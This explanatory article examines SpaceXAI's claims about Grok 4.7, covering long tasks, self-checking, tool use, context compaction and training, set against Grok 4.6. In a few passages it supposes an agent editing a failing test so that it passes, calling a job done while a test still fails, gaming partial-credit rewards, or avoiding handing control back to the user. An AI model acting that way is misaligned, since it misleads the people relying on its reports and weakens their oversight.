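# Grok 4.7: long autonomous work, tool use and self-evaluation

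## What Grok 4.7 is and what SpaceXAI said about it

Grok 4.7 is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write text, including computer code, in response to requests. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence business of the rocket company SpaceX, released it on 21 September 2026. SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), presented it as the company's most capable model for coding and for "knowledge work", meaning the documents, analyses and presentations that lawyers, nurses or financial analysts produce in their jobs. Grok 4.6 had come out forty days earlier, on 12 August, with its own launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). Much of what SpaceXAI said about Grok 4.7 is hard to judge without comparing the two posts.

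The Grok models began at xAI, a startup that Elon Musk founded. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that xAI merged with another company in 2025 and then became part of SpaceX, which gained several AI data centres along with the models. Peers calls the unit SpaceXAI in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, but some partners still call the developer "xAI".

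SpaceX also bought Cursor, the maker of a popular AI code editor. *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, Hall's report for the news site 9to5Mac, dates the acquisition to June 2026, though Peers was still calling Cursor a soon-to-be subsidiary in July. By September, Cursor and SpaceXAI were part of the same group of companies, so results from Cursor's own benchmark are not independent.

On launch day people could use Grok 4.7 in Cursor, in Grok Build (SpaceXAI's own coding agent) and through the Grok API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. SpaceXAI also mentioned third-party coding tools, model routers and cloud platforms, without naming any. GitHub (2026) announced the same day that it was gradually rolling the model out in its coding assistant, Copilot, to the Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. Copilot users could pick it in five code editors, a command-line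 tool, the Copilot app and a cloud agent. It was on by default for Business and Enterprise customers, unless an administrator had switched it off.

### One bug, and the terms it explains

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6* (2026), the documentation page for the earlier model, includes a sample request to find, fix and explain the bug in one line of JavaScript. The line is meant to return the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value once the list is in order. It sorts the list and then takes the item at the position equal to half the list's length.

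With three numbers, half the length is 1.5, and no item is at that position, so the function returns nothing useful. With four numbers, it returns the third instead of the average of the second and third. A less obvious fault is that JavaScript's sort orders numbers as if they were words by default, so 10 comes before 2.

A model reads this request as a few dozen *tokens*, units of text that are often parts of words. Developers count and price a model's reading and writing in tokens. The most text a model can take into account at once is its *context window*, which SpaceXAI puts at 500,000 tokens for Grok 4.6. Writing a median function will never come near that limit, but a job of several hours in a large codebase can, because every file the model opens and every error message it receives adds tokens. For long jobs, the documentation recommends compaction, which replaces the earlier record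 with a shorter version.

A model with no tools would answer the request in one go, giving the corrected line and explaining the error without running the code. An *agent* is the same kind of model in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The software around the model that makes this possible is the *harness*. Suppose the model outputs a request to run the function on the list 1, 2, 3. That request is a *tool call*. The harness runs the code and reports back that the function returned nothing. The model then changes the line so that the position rounds down, requests another run and gets 2, the right answer.

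If the agent stops there, it hands over a function that is still broken. The default sort puts 2, 9 and 10 in the order 10, 2, 9, so the function returns 2 instead of the median, 9. The agent might notice during the work that one passing test on single-digit numbers proves little, and try a list with a 10 in it. This is *progress evaluation*, which means judging partway through what is done, what is failing and whether to go on. Or the agent might compare the finished job with the request before handing it over, and find that it has fixed the line but not explained the bug, which the user also asked for. This is *output review*, and *self-evaluation* covers both kinds of checking. A *trajectory* is the full record of the attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer.

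How much the model reasons before it answers or acts depends partly on a setting called *reasoning effort*. Grok 4.6 has four levels: low, medium, high (the default) and xhigh. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs*, which tracks changes to the company's documentation, recorded on 4 September that the accepted levels and the default vary by model. The setting matters for any claim about longer work, because users who raise it can expect the same model to reason more on the same task. SpaceXAI's results table in the launch post compared Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high, except for one coding test on which both ran at high.

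The last term is *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. As Deutscher explains, it follows a first phase that produces a base model. For the median function, the developers would let the model try the repair many times, run each result against a set of tests and make the choices behind the passing attempts more likely in future. What the model learns depends heavily on the tests. If they include a list with a 10 in it, an attempt that checked widely is more likely to pass, so checking becomes more common, but if they contain only 1, 2, 3, the careless repair scores just as well. SpaceXAI changed both stages for Grok 4.7, using a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run.

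### The company's words about Grok 4.7

The launch post contains only a few brief statements about how the model behaves during a task. In the opening paragraph, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.7 "works longer on difficult tasks" and "checks its own work more carefully". In a later paragraph on training, the company added that the model is better at "verifying its own work and managing longer context".

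SpaceXAI doesn't say what Grok 4.7 "works longer" than, though Grok 4.6 is the natural baseline, since the next sentence of the post compares the two on price and speed. "Longer" could mean more hours, more steps or more tokens, or that the model gives up less readily. An agent that keeps making the same failed repair to the median function also works longer, so working longer is an advantage only if it gets more tasks done.

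The post has no figure for how long Grok 4.7 or Grok 4.6 worked. It includes a chart of results on CursorBench 4.0, Cursor's test of longer-running coding tasks, which readers can view by cost, tokens or steps. The chart compares Grok 4.7 with models from OpenAI and Anthropic but leaves out Grok 4.6, so it doesn't measure any change between the two. The post also has scores for both Grok models on two sets of tasks, labeled "multi-hour office work" and "multi-hour terminal work" (a terminal is a window for typing commands to a computer). These scores are better evidence of a change, but they measure the quality or success of the work rather than how many hours the model spent on it, and a model could score higher while finishing sooner.

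The two phrases about checking make the same claim, and SpaceXAI did not explain what the checking involves. In the median example, the model might run the code on a harder list, reread the code, or compare the result with what the user asked for, and each of these catches different mistakes. The post doesn't report how many of its own errors the model caught, or how often it declared a job finished when it was not. A reader can take the claim as the developer's impression from its own testing, which is some evidence of improvement but doesn't show how large the improvement is.

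"Managing longer context" could mean that Grok 4.7 has a larger context window than Grok 4.6's 500,000 tokens, or that it makes better use of a window of the same size. The launch post doesn't give the window size for Grok 4.7.

In its notice, GitHub described the model as a successor to Grok 4.6 for "agentic coding and complex, multistep workflows", but did not mention self-checking or give any test results. The phrase "long-horizon processing" in the headline of Deutscher's report is the news outlet's own and does not appear in SpaceXAI's post.

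### Where the fuller description comes from

A fuller description of Grok 4.7 credits it with working longer on difficult tasks, using tools, evaluating its own progress and reviewing its output before delivery. Only the first item matches the launch post's wording. The other three do not appear in the launch post, GitHub's notice or Deutscher's report. Unless SpaceXAI used these words elsewhere, the description is a generous paraphrase, because it splits a general remark about checking into two abilities and adds tool use.

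Each added item has some basis in what SpaceXAI wrote. "Checks its own work" can fairly be read as reviewing output before delivery, but it could also mean checking halfway through, and SpaceXAI did not say which it meant. The closest match for evaluating progress is in SpaceXAI's August text about the previous model, Grok 4.6, which described it "checking its own work before moving on". That plainly refers to a check in the middle of a task.

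In its launch post, SpaceXAI takes it for granted that Grok 4.7 uses tools. There is little reason to doubt this, since terminal work requires running commands and the company offered the model through coding harnesses, whose purpose is to supply tools. Tool use was also not new, as the documentation for Grok 4.6 had already listed web search, search of the social network X, code execution and function calling, which lets a developer add further tools.

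The idea of review before delivery may also come from the Grok Bot harness, the software behind SpaceXAI's assistant of that name. Deutscher reported that the harness lets several agents share a piece of work and check the accuracy of each other's output. The launch post mentions the harness but doesn't describe this feature. One agent checking another also differs from a model checking itself, because the second agent might not share the first one's mistaken assumption about how JavaScript sorts numbers.

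### What the company had already said about Grok 4.6

In August SpaceXAI had introduced Grok 4.6 with "a particular focus on long-running agents". A week later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), which announced the model's arrival on Amazon's cloud service, again described it as "built for long-running agents". Partners described the model similarly. Microsoft's *grok 4.6*, the entry in its cloud service's catalogue, lists improvements in "long-horizon problem solving" and recommends the model for tasks that need planning, tool use and extended context. GitHub (2026) reported on 14 August that in its internal testing Grok 4.6 did especially well on longer tasks "requiring sustained reasoning and tool use".

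| Behaviour | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Grok 4.7, September 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | SpaceXAI: "stays with complex tasks across many steps" | SpaceXAI: "works longer on difficult tasks" | Stronger version of an old claim; no duration for either model |
| Checking its own work | SpaceXAI: "more self-testing and verification" on longer trajectories | SpaceXAI: "checks its own work more carefully" | Stronger version of an old claim; no measurement for either model |
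| Long context | SpaceXAI: a window of 500,000 tokens | SpaceXAI: better at "managing longer context" | New as a claim of improvement; no window size or test of context handling |
| Using tools | GitHub: especially good results on longer tasks that need tools | No direct statement in the launch post | Old claim, not repeated |
| Grok Bot harness | No mention in the launch post | SpaceXAI: training to "natively understand" the harness | New; no separate measurement |
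| Office documents | SpaceXAI: can turn an idea into a polished "work artifact" | SpaceXAI: better at documents and presentations | Stronger version of an old claim; scores on two benchmarks of professional work |

SpaceXAI had already presented Grok 4.6 as the model for long-running agents, and the September post made a stronger version of the same claim for Grok 4.7.

SpaceXAI made a narrower claim about self-checking in Grok 4.6 than in Grok 4.7. For Grok 4.6, it said its staff "started to see" more self-testing on longer trajectories, but not how often this happened. Hall's report on the launch dropped the restriction to longer work and said the model can increasingly test its own output. By September, SpaceXAI itself was describing checking as a general trait of Grok 4.7. If both of the company's statements are accurate, a behaviour that had begun to show up in August had become more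 reliable forty days later. That is plausible, because Grok 4.7 had a longer training run weighted towards tasks of many hours, in which unchecked mistakes have more time to do damage. But SpaceXAI could just as easily have written the second statement about a model that had changed only slightly.

There was less outside testimony for Grok 4.7, however, than for Grok 4.6. GitHub gave no figures when it described its internal tests of Grok 4.6, and it has a commercial interest in the models it offers, but its staff had used the model on long tasks with tools. The notice for Grok 4.7 repeats the general description almost word for word but doesn't mention any such tests. This hardly counts against the newer model, since a short launch-day notice may leave out testing for many reasons. But at launch, only SpaceXAI had said that Grok 4.7 could work for longer and check its work more carefully.

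SpaceXAI published higher benchmark scores for Grok 4.7 than for Grok 4.6. The scores prove that results improved, but they don't prove the behavioural claims, because models can get the same result in different ways. A larger base model might write the median function correctly at the first attempt, including the sort order, without needing to check it, while a weaker model could reach the same line of code and the same score by testing its repair on five different lists.

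## Working longer on a task

In SpaceXAI's phrase "works longer on difficult tasks", "longer" could mean more hours, more steps, more tokens or a larger job. Researchers measure the size of a job by the time a skilled person would need to do it. These four quantities often don't increase together.

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a slow test suite and report whether it passes. The agent issues one command, waits three hours and writes one sentence. This takes two steps and fewer than a hundred tokens, and would need two minutes of a programmer's attention. Another user asks an agent to document sixty functions. The agent reads the files and writes 30,000 tokens in ten minutes, where a programmer would have needed a full day. By clock time, the first agent worked eighteen times as long as the second.

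### Which "longer" SpaceXAI means

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds at a given rate, often 50%. Human time is the fairest measure for comparing models because a slow model doesn't get a longer horizon by taking longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, running the model on the same tasks and fitting a curve of success against human time. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, whether it spends ten minutes or two days on each.

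Neither launch post gives a time horizon from METR or anyone else, nor does SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company's longer technical account of the earlier model. SpaceXAI's published claims mix the other meanings of "working longer".

| Source | Statement | Meaning of "longer" |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 launch post | Grok 4.6 "stays with complex tasks across many steps" | Steps |
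| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 model card | Grok 4.6 completes "longer and more challenging tasks" than its predecessors | Size of the job, probably in human time |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 model card | An early version worked on one project for "five real-world hours" | Clock time |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.7 launch post | Grok 4.7 "works longer on difficult tasks" | Clock time, steps or tokens |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.7 launch post | Training favoured "problems that take many hours to complete" | Clock time or human time |

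In August, SpaceXAI was advertising that Grok 4.6 could do bigger jobs with less work. According to the model card, it uses "fewer steps and fewer output tokens than other frontier models". By September, the company was advertising that Grok 4.7 works longer. Both claims can be true, since the first compares Grok with rival models and the second presumably compares it with Grok 4.6.

Descriptions of a single benchmark can differ on how long its tasks take. The August model card describes the tasks in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, as "multi-week" professional projects, which must refer to human time. In September, SpaceXAI labelled version 1.1 of the benchmark "multi-hour office work", which could refer to the model's time or a person's.

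The five-hour project gives the most concrete duration that SpaceXAI has published for either model. Its staff asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that serves Grok's chat replies. The agent worked through 297 candidate optimisations, about one a minute, and proposed seven code changes. Three are now in production, where they speed up prompt reading by 3.1% and reply writing by 1.5%. An engineer would surely need more than a minute to try out each optimisation, so the job would probably have taken a person far longer than five hours. But this is a single run that SpaceXAI chose to publish, and it has not said how many others failed.

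The best outside evidence of a change between Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 is their token use. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), which draws on tests by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports that the newer model wrote about twice as many output tokens on the same work. The article's main cost figures, $3.74 a task against $1.86, exaggerate the difference because Grok 4.7 ran at xhigh reasoning effort and Grok 4.6 at high. With both at high, Grok 4.7 still cost about 47% more per task. The price per token had not changed, so the newer model was almost certainly using more tokens. Because SpaceXAI serves both models at the same speed, writing more tokens also takes more time.

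So Grok 4.7 does work longer than Grok 4.6 in a plain sense, but the test tasks were mostly short. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 15 minutes per task for Grok 4.6 at xhigh on its index of benchmarks. Grok 4.7 might write more on tasks of that length because it is wordier, and the figures don't show how it behaves in the sixth hour of a hard task.

### Why long tasks are hard

Much of the difficulty of long tasks comes from the number of steps an agent must get right. Suppose a task needs *n* correct steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p* and never repairs an error. The probability of finishing is then *p*^*n*. An agent that is right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 90%.

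The same formula gives the longest task an agent can finish half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is about 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more reliable one can handle tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that every step matters, that an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more or less likely, and that no error gets fixed. Real tasks break all four assumptions, sometimes in ways that help the agent. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps, for example, reaches 99.9% if it catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors. In the five-hour optimisation project, most steps didn't need to succeed, because a failed experiment took about a minute and did no harm. The agent threw away nearly all of its 297 candidates and still produced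 something useful.

An agent's errors can lead to further errors, which makes a long task harder to complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. At each turn, the model received new words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

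Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of context length, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. At the same length, models made more errors when the record already contained errors, an effect the researchers called self-conditioning. Making the model larger didn't remove this effect, but letting it reason before each answer largely did.

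These findings favour Grok 4.7 because it has a larger base model and reasons before it acts. However, they come from 2025 models on a toy problem. An agent working on real code gets error messages and test results that can alert it to a mistake, while the adding task gave no such feedback.

SpaceXAI's August results can be used to check the formula on newer models and realistic work. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of substantial software tasks, Grok 4.5 scored 54% and Grok 4.6 scored 65.9%. If failures came only from independent slips, Grok 4.6 made about a third fewer slips per step. The same improvement would have raised Grok's score on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take several hours and millions of tokens, from 29.4% to about 44%, but SpaceXAI reported 31.9%.

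The two benchmarks use different tasks and harnesses, and some of the gap may be noise. Still, the improvement didn't compound as the formula predicts. One possible reason is that very long tasks often fail for reasons other than accumulated small errors, such as a step the model can't do or a gradual drift from the user's request. An agent with either problem can become more reliable at ordinary steps but finish few extra tasks.

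### How SpaceXAI trained the two models

SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated on the day of the August launch, lists Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. The extra training had three stages.

The first stage, which SpaceXAI calls supplemental training, ran longer than it had for Grok 4.5. The data included engineering texts, model-written data on reasoning and advanced technical subjects, and anonymised records of people's work in Cursor. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Grok 4.5 produced the example trajectories at different levels of reasoning effort and in different harnesses, and SpaceXAI used models to filter out the faulty ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning on agent tasks. These covered office work, general coding, and specialised jobs such as web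 development, computer-aided design and speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

SpaceXAI has disclosed much less about Grok 4.7. The launch post mentions a larger base model, a longer reinforcement learning run and a harder mix of tasks, weighted towards those that take many hours. It doesn't give the number of tasks, the length of the run or the scoring method.

According to tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*, Elon Musk wrote on X on 28 July that Grok 4.6 would have 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and Grok 4.7 would have 2.1 trillion. The August model card placed Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale model family", which matches Musk's first figure and makes his second more believable. In its launch post for Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI described the new base model's size only as "larger".

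Musk's other forecasts were less accurate. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported that Musk expected the new model would run slightly slower but use tokens more efficiently. At launch, it ran at the same speed as Grok 4.6, and it used more tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests.

SpaceXAI changed both the base model and the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.7, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of any improvement came from practice on long tasks. Grok 4.6's gains over Grok 4.5 are easier to trace, because the two share a base model and the gains must have come from later stages of training.

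### How training can lengthen useful work

Moving an online shop's records from an old database to a new one might take about 300 steps. A larger base model is likely to make fewer mistakes in each command, which raises *p* throughout the job. Imitation then gives the model examples of how a long job goes, such as reading an error message and trying something else, or carrying on after the first table has moved. Grok 4.5 produced these examples, so filtering can remove its bad trajectories but can't supply a good 300-step trajectory that it never produced.

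Reinforcement learning can go further, because the model generates its own attempts and some of them may be better than any example. In the database job, the training might go like this:

1. The model attempts the migration many times. Some attempts stop after 80 steps and declare the job done, some lose track of which tables they have moved, and a few finish.
2. A program compares the old and new databases and scores each attempt.
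3. The developers adjust the model so that the choices in the high-scoring attempts become more likely.
4. The model tries again, on this job and thousands of others, and more of its attempts reach the end.

The attempts that finish will tend to share habits such as keeping a list of the tables already moved, or going back to the user's request before stopping. These habits make almost no difference on a ten-step task, so training on short tasks does little to teach them, which is the argument for weighting the training towards long problems. That weighting may also make the model more thorough on all tasks, including short ones that don't need it, which would fit the higher cost per task that Digital Matters reported.

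Training of this kind gets harder as tasks get longer, especially if the only reward comes at the end. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 300-step task about 5% of the time. If the developers run eight attempts at each task and train the agent by comparing them, all eight will fail about two times in three, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. At 500 steps, all eight fail about 95% of the time, and nearly all of the computing time is wasted.

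Successful attempts are also hard to learn from. One might contain 290 sensible steps, eight pointless ones and two lucky guesses, and a single score at the end can't separate them. The simplest methods strengthen all 300 equally. After a failed attempt, they may weaken 299 good steps because of one bad one. These errors average out over enough attempts, but long attempts are slow to collect. If each takes five hours, fewer than 150 consecutive rounds fit in a month. Developers can update the model while attempts are still running, but then the longest attempts come partly from an outdated version.

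One remedy is to reward partial progress, so the scoring program could give credit for each table that arrives intact. The model may then learn to collect partial credit without finishing, for instance by moving only the easy tables. Developers can also begin with short tasks and lengthen them as the success rate rises, or start some attempts halfway through a job. SpaceXAI hasn't disclosed whether it used any of these methods for Grok 4.7.

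If SpaceXAI means that the training problems take the model many hours, the training is slow and expensive but gives the model real practice at keeping its work coherent over a very long trajectory. If it means that they would take a person many hours, the model may finish each one in twenty minutes, and the training is far cheaper but gives less of that practice.

### What happens when the context window fills

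The context window also limits long jobs. Digital Matters lists Grok 4.7's window as 500,000 tokens, the same as Grok 4.6's, so SpaceXAI's claim about "managing longer context" must refer to using the same window better.

A model that writes 70 tokens a second without a break would fill that window in about two hours, and tool results fill it faster. Cost becomes a problem before the window is full, because a model keeps no memory between requests and the harness has to resend the whole record at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record reaches 200,000 tokens after about 100 steps and fills the window after about 250. By step 100, the harness has sent about ten million tokens. SpaceXAI charges a quarter of the normal input price for most of these, because it has stored copies of text the model already processed. But Digital Matters notes that SpaceXAI doubles every rate on a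 request that exceeds 200,000 tokens.

SpaceXAI recommends compaction as the remedy. *Context Compaction*, a developers' guide that still uses the company's old name, xAI, explains how it works. The harness sends the whole conversation to a separate service, which returns one block of data that replaces everything so far. The harness then puts this block at the start of its next request. The block preserves the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), attached files, the model's earlier reasoning and a condensed record of the exchanges. It leaves out lengthy tool output and most of the back-and-forth. In the guide's sample response, 45 messages and 12,000 tokens shrink to a record of 800 tokens.

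An agent can compact its conversation as often as it needs to, so in principle a job can go on indefinitely. But the service can't compact a conversation that is already too long for the window. If the conversation is at 480,000 tokens and the next command returns a 30,000-token log, it becomes too long to compact, and the harness has to cut something out by other means. A carefully designed harness therefore compacts well before the limit, either every few turns or whenever the conversation passes a chosen size.

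The condensed record is one-fifteenth as long as the original, so the model can't literally continue "as if the full history were still there", as xAI says it does. In the database job, suppose a test log from the second hour contained a warning that some customer names had lost their accents. If the warning looked minor and the condensed record left it out, the agent would have no reason to look for it in the ninth hour. Or suppose the user said in a message that nobody should touch the billing table. That instruction would survive compaction only if the condensed record included it. The system prompt always survives, so it is a better place for firm limits on a long job.

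Repeated compaction adds to the risk, since each new record condenses the one before. If a given detail has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. The guide suggests using a smaller, faster model for frequent compaction, which saves money but may leave the choice of what to keep to a weaker model. The block is also encrypted, so a developer can't read it to see what is missing.

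Compaction can improve an agent's work as well as let it run longer. xAI argues that a shorter record keeps the model's attention on the current task and away from stale tool output. The self-conditioning experiments lend this some support, because a summary that leaves out old mistakes gives the model fewer to imitate. But a summary can also keep a wrong conclusion and drop the evidence against it. Suppose the agent decides in the third hour that all the customer records have moved. If the summary keeps that decision but omits the log that contradicts it, the agent will base the rest of the job on the error.

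An agent can guard against some of these losses by keeping notes in a file outside the context window. For the database job, a list of finished tables and open problems would remain available after any number of compactions, but it would help only if the agent kept it accurate and read it.

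## Using tools

Everything an agent does beyond writing text, such as running a test or adding to its notes, it does through tool calls.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders above $50, and the owner asks an agent to include orders of exactly $50. Before the model starts, the harness adds a description of each tool to the context. The four tools in this harness search the code, read a file, edit a file and run a command. Each description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the details a request must contain.

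The model then writes a request in the format described. A request to edit a file might look like this:

```
{"tool": "edit", "file": "delivery.py",
 "old_text": "total > 50", "new_text": "total >= 50"}
```

The harness checks the model's request against the tool's description, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. If a detail in the request is missing or has the wrong name, the harness usually returns an error, and the model can try again. The model reads the result or error, then either requests another tool or gives its final answer.

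A model writes tool calls as part of its ordinary text output. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that the model has learned in training to write requests in a set form, which the software around it recognises and acts on. A model can therefore get a tool call wrong in the same ways as any other text.

The whole delivery job might take six calls:

| Call | Model's request | Result from the harness |
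|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for `free_delivery` | One match, in `delivery.py`: `free_delivery = total > 50` |
| 2 | In `delivery.py`, replace `total > 50` with `total >= 50` | Edit made |
| 3 | Run the tests | 41 pass and 1 fails: the basket page adds $4.99 for delivery to a $50 order |
| 4 | Read `basket.py` | The basket page has its own rule: `if subtotal > 50` |
| 5 | In `basket.py`, replace `subtotal > 50` with `subtotal >= 50` | Edit made |
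| 6 | Run the tests | All 42 pass |

After the sixth result, the model tells the owner what it changed.

Even the simple edits in this job can go wrong. If `basket.py` also offered free gift wrapping when `subtotal > 50`, the old text in call 5 would match two places. Replacing both would also change the gift-wrapping rule, which nobody asked for. The University of Washington's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* recommends that the harness report the ambiguity and prompt the model to quote more of the surrounding code until the text matches only one place.

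### Having a tool, choosing it and using its result

An agent that can search the web but can't edit files couldn't do the delivery job, however capable its model. The harness developer is responsible for adding an edit tool, which requires no change to the model.

The model has to choose the right tool. It might search the web for advice on delivery rules when the answer is in the shop's own code, or pick the right tool but give it the wrong file.

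The model also has to draw the right conclusion from the result, which it can fail to do even when its tool calls are perfectly formed. After the failed test in call 3, it might assume that its first edit hadn't saved and repeat it. It might also change the test so that $4.99 counts as correct, or tell the owner that the job is done because 41 of 42 tests pass.

Models with the same tools can get very different results. In the legal benchmark that SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.6, the evaluation company Vals AI gave the models six tools, for reading, editing, writing and finding files, searching text and running commands. According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 scored 15.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.5%. Legal knowledge and drafting standards also affect those scores, so the gap doesn't measure tool use alone.

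Newer models don't always use tools better. On DeepSearchQA, a test of questions that need several rounds of searching, Grok 4.6 answered 81.6% correctly in August, while Grok 4.5 answered 85.3%. The difference is small enough that it may be noise, but it goes against the general rise in Grok 4.6's scores.

### Which tools Grok has, and what changed in September

SpaceXAI's documentation for Grok 4.6 lists four tools. *Overview*, the company's guide to tools, explains how they work. The company updated the guide on 10 October under the name SpaceXSI.

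| Tool | What it lets the model do | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Request any function that a developer has described, such as a database query | The developer's own software |
| Web search | Search the web and open pages | The company's servers |
| X search | Search posts, users and threads on X | The company's servers |
| Code execution | Run Python code in an isolated environment | The company's servers |

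The company runs the whole loop for the three tools on its own servers, so a developer can send one question and receive an answer that took several searches. With function calling, the developer's software receives each request and controls how it is handled. A harness that edits files on a user's computer has to work this way, because the company's servers can't reach those files. The company charges for tokens and for the use of its tools, so the cost of a question depends partly on how many calls the model makes.

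The October guide uses Grok 4.7 in its sample code, with web search, X search and code execution switched on. It also lists image generation and a search of the user's uploaded documents. Both tools predate Grok 4.7, though they don't appear in the documentation for Grok 4.6. Tech Dev Notes recorded that guides to both already used Grok 4.6 in their examples on 12 August, the day that model came out.

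The launch post for Grok 4.7 doesn't name any new tools either. The basic tools are older than both models. xAI introduced web search, access to X and remote code execution for agents alongside Grok 4.1 Fast.

In the post, SpaceXAI's only statement about harnesses is that it trained Grok 4.7 to "natively understand" Grok Bot's. SpaceXAI said this training made the model better at "conversational tasks and general knowledge work", but gave no results measured inside Grok Bot. It did not say that the model chooses tools better, makes fewer faulty requests or reads results more accurately. SpaceXAI also claimed that the model checks its work better, which may involve tools, for example to run tests, but the company didn't make that connection.

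### Cursor, Grok Build and Grok Bot

Cursor's harness is the best documented of the three. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor developed it. In late 2024 the harness reported code errors after every edit, showed more of a file when the model tried to read too few lines, and capped the number of tool calls in a turn. As models improved, Cursor removed most of these aids and let the model fetch the information it needed.

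The team also raised the reliability of the tools themselves to at least 99%, and often 99.9%. Small differences in reliability compound over a long job, as they do with the model's own steps. Heule and Katz warn that failed calls left in the context waste tokens and can make later decisions worse, much as old mistakes did in the running-total experiments.

As of September, Grok Build was a coding agent that ran in a terminal. SpaceXAI publishes its code and describes it as a "coding agent harness". According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, it can search code, edit several files by search and replace, run commands and look things up on the web. Greyling's *Grok Build CLI* explains that it also has a plan mode, in which the agent can read and search freely but can write only a plan until the user approves it.

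Other software can use Grok Build as a component. TanStack's *Grok Build*, a guide for web developers, points out that this differs from calling a model directly. A program that uses function calling receives the model's request to edit a file and has to make the edit itself, whereas with Grok Build the harness makes the edits and the program receives a record of them.

Grok Bot is an assistant for office work. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot* describes one or more agents, called Bots, that work for the same user on a cloud computer with a browser, files and a terminal. A user might ask a Bot to find sales prospects in a customer database, research five of them and draft emails by morning.

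Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* says Grok Bot is apparently the first product of xAI and Cursor's combination, and that the company didn't seem to disclose which models the assistant used. Tech Dev Notes recorded the first documentation for Grok Bot on 11 August, so the assistant existed about six weeks before Grok 4.7. Since its earlier models apparently weren't disclosed, there is no clear baseline for judging how much Grok 4.7 improved it.

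At the end of November 2026, SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build, which was already the name of a terminal agent. In SpaceXAI's benchmark notes from August, "Grok Build harness" means the terminal agent's harness, and Cursor's is separate. In a December result, the same words might mean the former Cursor's harness. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the renamed product kept Cursor's agent harness, while *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) described a "rebuilt agent architecture". Both could be right if the company rebuilt only part of the harness, but a score from before the change may not hold for the renamed product.

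### What a model can learn from one harness

A developer can explain a harness to any capable model in the prompt, but those instructions take up tokens on every request, and the model may not follow them reliably in the middle of a long job. Training the model in the harness can make the same behaviour habitual, which is probably what SpaceXAI means by "natively understand".

The simplest thing a model learns about tools is their format. Heule and Katz write that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to remove and add, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Both companies' models can use either format, but they use more reasoning tokens and make more mistakes with an unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained to use.

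A model can also learn the conventions of a harness. SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps* says that Grok Bot's direct connections to services such as Gmail are more reliable than clicking through their websites. Suppose a model is trained to find an invoice in a mailbox. It might finish in three calls through the direct connection, but need thirty through the website and often get stuck. Reinforcement learning would then teach it to usually choose the direct connection, even without being told to.

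Knowing when to involve the user is harder to teach. In Grok Bot, the agent is supposed to do most of a job alone but hand over the computer for steps such as a bank's card verification or a test to block bots. If training rewarded only finished tasks, the model would learn to avoid stopping even when it should. If there were no penalty for asking the user questions, the model might ask about everything. The scoring has to penalize both mistakes, and SpaceXAI hasn't said how it handled this for Grok 4.7.

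### Whether the gains carry over to other harnesses

SpaceXAI offers Grok 4.7 in other companies' harnesses as well as its own, so it matters whether training on Grok Bot helps elsewhere. Some of it probably does, because reading an error message, noticing that a search missed something and trying a different tool are much the same skills in every harness. A model that learned them while sorting invoices could use them to fix the shop's delivery rule.

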